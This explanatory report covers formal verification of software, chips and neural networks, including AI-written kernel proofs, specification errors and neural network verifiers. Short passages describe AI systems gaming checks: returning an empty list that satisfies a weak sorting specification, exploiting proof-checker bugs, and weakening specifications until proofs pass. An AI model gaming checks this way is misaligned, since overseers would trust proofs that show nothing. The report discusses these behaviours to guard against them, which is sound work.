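Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. One agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. The programs use fixed-size numbers, so a proof has to rule out overflow and attempts to read past the end of a list, as well as show that the answer is right. EasyProver proved 84 percent of the statements about special cases but only 31 percent of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. It had 30 minutes for each statement, so more time might have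 raised these figures. Some of the unresolved statements may also be false.

Much of the progress seems to come from better general models. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without their system, but *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software verification tasks without special tools. The tools raised Fable 5's score from 96 to 100, and the run cost $118, or about $1.18 per task. The surrounding software still matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks in one coding environment and only 67 in another. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents also outperformed specialised systems in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

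In 2024 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for AI systems with proofs of safety, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would make a great many safety applications possible. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Contest problems are not research, so better evidence for the forecast came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The experts seem to have been roughly right about theorem proving, but the safety applications are at a much earlier stage.

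### An operating system kernel in 102 days

Researchers have tested AI on seL4's proofs, which come from a large, real project, and the results in early 2026 were modest. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows language models misusing a proof command common in seL4 and citing lemmas that don't exist. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on seL4's proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had left out of the training data. It proved 52 percent of them. The best previous result was 27 percent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

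This does not mean that the model could have done half the work on seL4, because people had already stated each theorem and the model also received relevant definitions and lemmas. Most of the labour in seL4's first refinement step went into the invariants, which people had to discover as well as prove.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went much further. With help from the coding agent Claude Code, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly that MIT uses for teaching. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification. It also runs on several processor cores at once and accepts interrupts while it works, so the proof had to handle concurrency that seL4's proof largely avoids.

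One of their theorems states that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can then print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. For this to be true, the kernel has to start the right programs, read the disk correctly and keep processes from damaging each other's memory, even if the power fails at any moment. The theorem is about the binary file that the processor runs, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

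The project took 102 days, including the time to build its framework for reasoning about the hardware. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, that would be about seven person-months, compared with 11.5 person-years for the specifications and proof of seL4's C code. The comparison is not entirely fair to seL4, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich have long experience of verifying systems and could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing model of the processor. Their proof also doesn't show that the system will ever respond, or that one process cannot learn another's secrets, which the seL4 team did prove. Still, the difference is so large that AI must have greatly reduced the labour of proof.

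People still did much of the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and worked closely on the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But they did not have to inspect the 1.6 million lines of proofs, because Rocq checked that they prove the final theorems. A badly chosen intermediate lemma does no harm if the final theorem still follows. Only the final theorems and the rest of the trusted base, such as the model of the hardware, need to be right.

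### AI in chip verification

Chip engineers have given language models a more limited role. *Formal that "Floats" High* (December 2025) describes how Infineon's engineers used several models to write properties for a single-precision floating-point adder. One agent planned which properties to check, another wrote them, and others criticised and corrected them. A commercial tool then tried to prove each property, and engineers stepped in when the agents failed to converge.

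The engineers first gave the tool a reference model, a second version of the adder that they trusted. Two handwritten properties covered 98 percent of the items on the tool's coverage list, and the proof took less than a tenth of a second. GPT-5 wrote 15 properties. One failed, and many of the others repeated the same check. After human review, three remained, with the same coverage as the handwritten ones.

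When the engineers removed the reference model, the properties had to describe correct addition instead of comparing two circuits. After human review, GPT-5 reached 92 percent coverage with 21 properties, while the three older models reached between 67 and 79 percent. The models often made invalid assumptions or left out details such as rounding, so the engineers had to correct the properties extensively. The experiment covered only one adder and used models that are now more than a year old, but it suggests that the models were worse at specifying what the circuit should do than at comparing it with a known answer.

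Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of the 604 participants in the 2026 Siemens survey use AI in verification beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent describe it as broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods. Participants use AI mainly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and analyse coverage, so the 82.8 percent figure is weak evidence about AI's use in proof. The main obstacles they report are connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results, but not cost.

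### A sorting function that does not sort

Suppose we ask an AI system for a verified function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Our specification requires that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. The system returns this Lean code:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
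```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. Our mistake was forgetting to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Repairing the specification is harder than it looks. The table shows requirements added one at a time, with a wrong program that would still pass after each addition.

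| Requirement added | Wrong program that still passes | Output for 3, 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return an empty list | empty |
| The output is as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | Sort without duplicates, then repeat the largest number to fill the list | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
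| Every number occurs equally often in both | None | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The program in the fourth row correctly sorts every list without duplicates, so a tester who tried only such lists would miss the fault. The last requirement makes the three before it unnecessary because, together with the original condition on order, it allows exactly one output for each input.

Even this specification allows a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the program would be correct but too slow to use.

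AI can help find such gaps. We could have a prover try to show that the specification allows only one output for each input, which would fail for the first four rows. But many good specifications, such as seL4's, would also fail this check because they leave some choices open on purpose, and a specification that wrongly demanded descending order would pass.

Engineers can also insert faults into a correct program and check whether the verifier rejects it. Infineon put eight faults into its adder, and checking the properties detected all of them. Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet's specification in a similar way. This method is easy to automate, but it reveals a gap only if one of the inserted faults falls within it.

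### Wrong specifications in practice

Mistakes like the one in the sorting example are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak. Another 15 percent had been translated poorly from a different language, mostly by AI. So nearly a quarter of the accepted proofs in the sample showed something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

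People make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit the reference specifications that people had written for CLEVER. The agents found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted these findings. More than half of the errors were slips in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, for example, the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". Suppose P is "the input is positive" and Q is "the output is correct". The intended version requires a correct output only for positive inputs. The faulty version is false for every negative input, whatever the program does, so no program can satisfy it.

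Such errors can also defeat the checks meant to catch them. CLEVER judges a specification that an AI has written by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. If P and Q now stand for the two specifications, the proof has to show that for every program f

(for all inputs x: P(f, x)) if and only if (for all inputs x: Q(f, x))

Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, even if they have nothing else in common, because both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f. Claude, one of the agents, proved two such equivalences.

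A successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications. Comparing a specification with a second one written independently from the same description revealed far more of the errors.

The audit also shows that AI can reduce the work of writing specifications. When Sosso and colleagues let the agents write their own specifications and excluded four tasks with other defects, the best agent produced both a valid specification and a proved program for 96 percent of the remaining tasks. The agents themselves judged whether the specifications were valid, but the researchers inspected the best agent's work and found its judgements reliable.

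In 13 other tasks, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading. Many of the disagreements were about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. For instance, a description might ask for the largest number in a list without saying what to return for an empty list. A more capable AI could list the possible readings, but somebody still has to choose one. This is a small problem for a short function but a much larger one for an AI agent that acts in the world, because nobody has a precise description of safe behaviour to start from.

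People can sometimes cover a known gap by other means. The theorem about "echo hello world" limits what xv6 may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running the system and typing the command.

### Proof checkers under attack

An AI system that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may also find faults in the checker, like the ones in Lean's kernel and compiler in 2026. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the theorem in advance, limiting the axioms and running a second checker. In the experiments with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, Fable 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under stricter rules about axioms. The other 11 proofs may still be correct, but anyone who relies on them has to trust axioms that the stricter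 rules exclude.

Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that even with these precautions, their results depend on Lean's kernel. Relying on the kernel still requires much less trust than relying on a language model's own account of its reasoning. The kernel is small, many people study it, and fixing a bug in it protects every later proof. After a fix, users can also recheck any old proofs they have kept.

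### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, and adding a single feature to seL4 took about a person-year of proof repairs. *PROMISE* (2026), another project that tests AI on seL4, notes that these proofs require continuous maintenance.

AI could greatly reduce this work, because an agent can rerun the loop of errors and repairs after every change. But the proofs that agents write may be harder to maintain by hand. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, roughly ten times the ratio for the original seL4 proof, which had about 200,000 lines in total according to Zhang and colleagues. If the agents cannot repair the xv6 proof after a change, a person would have to work through a proof that nobody has read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the entire proof from Rocq to Lean, which is encouraging, but updating it through years of new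 kernel features is a different task.

New features usually change the specification as well. An agent that is allowed to edit the code, the proof and the specification can hide any error by weakening the specification until the proof succeeds. Developers can prevent this by requiring a person to approve every change to the final theorem. That review takes little time for "echo hello world", but the final theorem for a large commercial program may be thousands of lines long.

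## How is a property of a trained neural network proved?

A trained neural network is in some ways simpler than a C program. The basic kind has no loops or memory and is one long formula made of additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and ReLUs. But a verifier has only this formula to work with, because there is no designer's reasoning to follow.

### Stating the claim

Write f for the function that the network computes. A verification problem also needs a set X of allowed inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. The claim to prove is

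for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

Verifiers usually search the input set X for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the claim (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). X is usually a box, meaning that each input has a lower and an upper limit. The property is usually a list of linear inequalities, such as "the first output is larger than the second".

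The most widely studied property is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all small changes to a given input. An image classifier, for example, scores each label and picks the one with the highest score. For a photograph x0, the set X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x0 by at most a small number δ. The classifier is locally robust at x0 if it gives every image in X the same label as x0.

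Researchers study this property because small changes to an image can make a trained network misclassify it. The property can also be stated without defining a pedestrian, since it refers only to one photograph and its close neighbours. For the same reason, it guarantees little. A proof for one photograph doesn't cover the next one, or one with the same pedestrian a metre further left, because that shift changes many pixels by more than δ. If the network labels the original photograph wrongly, the proof shows that it gives all the neighbours the same wrong label.

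A stronger property, global robustness, requires similar outputs for any two inputs at most δ apart. A verifier can check it by running two copies of the network side by side, but this doubles the number of ReLUs and makes X the entire input space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) could prove it only for small networks.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Some networks have a specification that refers to what their inputs mean. The best-known examples are in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, its developers trained 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes.

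Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network is used for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

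Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with their verifier, Reluplex.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Counterexample found | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
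| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| If it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties about particular situations, each for one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The single counterexample in the last row showed that a network did not match the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice. The specification was wrong in that case, as it was in many of the benchmark tasks for verified code.

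The property about an approaching aircraft shows how narrow such claims can be. It applies only when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. None of the ten properties states that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft move.

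### Why every undecided ReLU can double the work

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. If we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can quickly prove or disprove the claim. But each ReLU that could be either active or inactive for inputs in X doubles the number of possible combinations. With 300 such ReLUs, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

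Katz and colleagues gave an argument that no method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. They showed how to turn a problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a OR b OR (NOT c)", and the problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the following expression computes this clause:

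1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the result is 1. If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 0. A network can compute every clause this way and add up the results. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all are satisfied, so a fast method for finding an input with that output would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

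The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude these. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, discovered that the part of the original proof meant to do this actually accepted every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also filled a second gap in the proof, so the theorem stands. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, which makes proving that none exists co-NP-complete, like equivalence checking for circuits.

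Simplifying the network's shape helps little. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one output and a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs). *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports that it is also hard for networks with one input and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) reports the same for networks at most four units wide. Fixing a limit on the number of ReLUs does help, because the running time then grows only polynomially with the rest of the network. As with circuits, these results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

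Reluplex exploits this by postponing the choice between active and inactive. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, and fixes the mismatch later. For example, it can check whether the two-unit network for |x|, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), can output at least 0.5 for an input between 0 and 1. Reluplex sets all values to zero, then raises the network's output to 0.5. To keep the sum right, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5, which no longer matches that ReLU's input of zero. It then raises that input to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero, so all the values match and Reluplex has found that x = 0.5 works without splitting the problem into cases.

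If the same ReLU needs repair five times, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest. Running time still grew quickly with the size of X. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1, probably because a larger box leaves more ReLUs undecided.

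### Interval bounds

Most newer verifiers begin by calculating limits that the network's values cannot exceed. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

- y1 = x1 + x2
- y2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(y1)
- h2 = ReLU(y2)
- z = h1 + h2

The claim is that z is at most 2.5 for every allowed input. This is true because the largest possible value of z is 2. But a verifier can't try every input, because there are infinitely many.

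Interval bound propagation calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each term with a positive weight and the lower limit of each term with a negative weight:

upper limit = (sum of w × u over positive weights w) + (sum of w × l over negative weights w) + constant

The lower limit uses the same formula with l and u swapped. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

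In the example, y1 and y2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. This range for z is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats h1 and h2 as unrelated when both depend on x2. They can never both be 2, since h1 is 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 is 2 only when x2 is −1.

Interval bounds take only about as much computation as running the network twice, but their errors build up from layer to layer. To measure this, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside a verifier with interval bounds. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the final result was practically unchanged. With four layers it was off by up to 5.6, and with six by almost 800.

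### Linear bounds

We can do better by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. A ReLU's graph has a bend at zero, but we can enclose it between two straight lines. If its input y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α × y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u × (y − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is certainly active or certainly inactive, and no approximation is necessary.

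In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is 0.5y + 1. Applying it to both ReLUs gives

z ≤ (0.5 × y1 + 1) + (0.5 × y2 + 1) = 0.5 × (y1 + y2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which interval bounds could not achieve. The limit has fallen from 4 to 3, but it is still above 2.5.

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), automates this calculation for networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to find. The lines depend on limits for every ReLU's input, so CROWN typically repeats the backward calculation for each layer. This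 takes much more computation than interval bounds.

α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes of the lower lines. Suppose we want a lower limit for z. The lower lines give

z ≥ α1 × y1 + α2 × y2

If both slopes are 1, the right side is 2 × x1, which can be as low as −2. If both are 0, the limit is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN starts with some slopes and improves them in small steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the result is sound even if the search stops early.

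Better slopes don't help prove that z is at most 2.5, because the calculation uses only the upper lines. No method that encloses each ReLU separately can bring the limit below 3. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both y1 and y2 are 1, and the upper line allows each ReLU to output 1.5. Researchers call this obstacle the convex relaxation barrier, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) discusses it.

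A verifier can get past the barrier by bounding several ReLUs together. In the example, the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 holds for every allowed input and would settle the claim at once. Finding useful joint inequalities for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz look for them only among a few ReLUs whose separate bounds seem especially loose. Adding this technique to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49 percent more robustness problems on small networks that classify handwritten digits.

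### Branch and bound

The other way is to split the problem into cases. Branch and bound first calculates limits for the whole problem. If these do not settle the claim, it splits the problem and repeats the procedure for each case.

In the example we first split on the sign of y1. If y1 is negative or zero, h1 is 0, so z equals h2, which is at most 2. This case is finished. If y1 is positive or zero, h1 equals y1, and the upper line for the other ReLU gives

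z ≤ y1 + 0.5 × y2 + 1 = 1.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 + 1 ≤ 3

This is still too high, so we split again on the sign of y2.

| Case | z | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≤ 0 | h2 | 2 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 | 2 × x1 | 2 |

Every case has a limit of 2, so we have proved the claim. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but we needed only three cases because the limits settled the first case without a second split. In a large network, settling a case early can avoid an enormous number of later cases.

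If the claim were false, the search would eventually reach a case that contains a counterexample. For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete if, once all the signs in a case are fixed, it solves that case exactly. The number of cases can still grow exponentially.

The condition that defines a case also contains useful information. β-CROWN exploits it by adding a multiple of each condition to the linear bounds. Suppose we want a lower limit for z in the case where y1 and y2 are both at least 0. There z = 2 × x1, and if we use only the limits on x1, z could be as low as −2. But subtracting a non-negative multiple of y1 or y2 can only make the right side smaller, so for any β1 and β2 that are at least 0

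z ≥ 2 × x1 − β1 × y1 − β2 × y2

If both multipliers are 1, the right side becomes 2 × x1 − 2 × x1 = 0, which is the correct limit. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers the way α-CROWN searches for slopes, so it doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for each case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

| Method | Upper limit for z | Cost |
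|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | about two runs of the network |
| CROWN | 3 | a backward calculation for each layer |
| α-CROWN | 3 | many such calculations while the slopes improve |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 2 | many calculations for each case, with exponentially many cases at worst |

Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete. When their bounds are too loose to settle a property, they return "unknown". A verifier should start with the methods that need the least computation.

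A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of the sign of a ReLU. If x1 is at most 0.5, the earlier limit x1 + 2 is at most 2.5. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, then y1 and y2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8y + 0.4. This gives z ≤ 1.6 × x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, so the two cases together prove the claim. Splitting inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but a network that processes photographs has thousands.

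Verifiers can also reuse facts from cases they have ruled out, as SAT solvers do. In the example, any input with z above 2.5 would need a positive y1. This remains true if we later check the same claim for a smaller box, so the verifier could skip half of the search. According to Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, existing verifiers typically discard such facts after each problem. They added a SAT solver to Marabou that stores the facts and applies them to later problems, which made solving a series of related problems up to 1.9 times faster.

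### Softmax and attention

Large language models rely on a mechanism called attention, which is much harder to bound than a ReLU. It lets the network combine information from different words in a text. For each pair of words, the network calculates a score by multiplying numbers that represent one word by numbers that represent the other. A function called softmax then turns the scores s1 to sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

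weight of word i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Finally, the network multiplies the numbers for each word by its weight and adds them up.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary ReLU network multiplies only by fixed numbers. Suppose p and q each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the best linear bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. Splitting both ranges in half gives four cases and a maximum error of 1/4. Splitting them again gives 16 cases and a maximum error of 1/16. Further splits keep shrinking the error but never eliminate it, whereas a single split at 0 makes a ReLU exact.

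Softmax also makes each weight depend on all the scores. With two scores between −1 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately must allow both to be 0.88 at once, although they always add up to 1. This is the same kind of error as in the two-ReLU example, but a language model may have thousands of interdependent weights and repeats the calculation in every layer.

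Bournez and colleagues point out that for smooth functions such as tanh, exact verification requires solving equations with exponentials, and whether a program can always do this depends on unproven mathematical hypotheses. The usual remedy is to accept a small tolerance in the output. The verifier then only has to distinguish networks that come within δ of a forbidden output from networks that always stay more than 2δ away. Even this version is NP-complete for networks six units wide. Softmax also contains exponentials, so similar difficulties arise for attention.

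A program can still calculate sound bounds, but they may be far too loose to prove anything useful. The software library behind α-CROWN and β-CROWN can calculate them for transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

### No parts with a purpose of their own

Like a circuit, a trained network has exactly defined behavior, because its weights and rounding rules determine its output for every input. Verifiers usually treat the numbers as exact, although the real network rounds its results. A verifier's own rounding can also cause errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and recalculated when it became too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

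The more important difference is that each part of a circuit has its own specification. The proofs for the 64-bit adder and Arm's multipliers relied on knowing what each full adder or each additional bit should contribute to the result. In a trained network, nobody can write down what the 17th unit in the third layer should output, because training adjusted all the units together and only the final output had to be right.

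A verifier therefore usually has to work on the whole network. The limits it calculates for the inner units are a kind of intermediate lemma, but they depend on the chosen box X and don't describe a unit's purpose. If we move the box to another photograph, the verifier has to calculate them again. If the developers retrain the network, the old proofs no longer apply even to the same photograph. Intel's engineers, by contrast, could reuse much of their work on one processor for the next, because an adder has the same function in both chips.

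### Training for verifiability

The seL4 team designed their kernel to be easier to verify. Developers can't design a network's weights by hand, but they can change the training objective to favor networks that are easier to verify.

Ordinary training reduces only the network's error on the examples themselves. Certified training also calculates bounds for a small box around each example. It takes the worst outputs that the bounds allow, with the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, and minimises a mixture of the two errors:

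total error = (1 − k) × ordinary error + k × worst-case error

The bounds are formulas in the weights, so training can reduce the worst-case error in the usual way. Developers typically begin with a tiny box and enlarge it gradually, because an untrained network's bounds are too loose to guide training. A separate verifier can check the finished network, so nobody has to trust the training.

The two-ReLU network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose the network correctly outputs 2 for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Interval bounds cannot prove that z is at most 2.5, because they give a limit of 4. Training could lower that limit to 2.5 by multiplying the output by 0.625, but the output for this input would then fall from 2 to 1.25. The original network already satisfied the claim, so the accuracy was lost only because the proof method was weak. With linear bounds, a factor of about 0.83 would be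 enough, and the output would fall only to about 1.67.

Real training adjusts all the weights and can often find a better compromise. But tighter bounds don't always produce better networks, because they take more computation and can be harder to optimise.

Training can also penalise ReLUs that are not certain to stay active or stay inactive throughout the box, since a verifier has to split on these. But if every ReLU stays in one state, the network is a linear function on the entire box. That is acceptable for tiny changes to a photograph, where the answer should hardly vary, but not for a large region in which the network has to make complicated distinctions.

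The loss of accuracy is small for simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits and much larger for colour photographs. It also grows with δ, so developers have to choose between a network that is right more often and one whose answers they can prove stable over a wider range.

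## How large a network can be verified today, and for which properties?

Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set during training), but they still fail on many questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A network's size matters less than how many inputs may vary, how far they may vary, and what kinds of layers the network has. Existing proofs about language models mostly cover tiny models, single layers or single prompts.

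### The 2026 competition

The best record of what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results presented in July 2026. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory.

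Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which normally could total at most six hours. The limit was 20 seconds for some small text classifiers, about two minutes for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and 20 minutes on average for the largest network. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, got nothing for giving up, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the main track's 24 benchmarks received 100.

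| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
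| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 percent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting into cases. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so splitting matters mostly for proofs. Vibecheck's two developers had the coding agent Claude Code write their tool in two months, and its results came close to those of a verifier that researchers had been improving for years. Agate's poor result was partly due to a late bug that made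 its counterexamples invalid.

The 94 percent success rate applies to this set of benchmarks, not to neural networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances came from a single benchmark of networks with about 4,000 parameters. The winning team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and the participants voted on which ones to include in the main track. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

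| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
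| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Some properties of the ACAS Xu networks originally took days to verify, and attempts to verify others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within 116 seconds each.

### Why parameter count misleads

VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. The reason is the properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 colour values of a photograph. If only one colour value varies, it affects just 576 of the roughly 3.2 million units in the first layer, and the rest stay fixed. The effect spreads in later layers, but if it stays small, most ReLUs are still certain to be active or certain to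 be inactive, so the verifier has to split few of them into separate cases.

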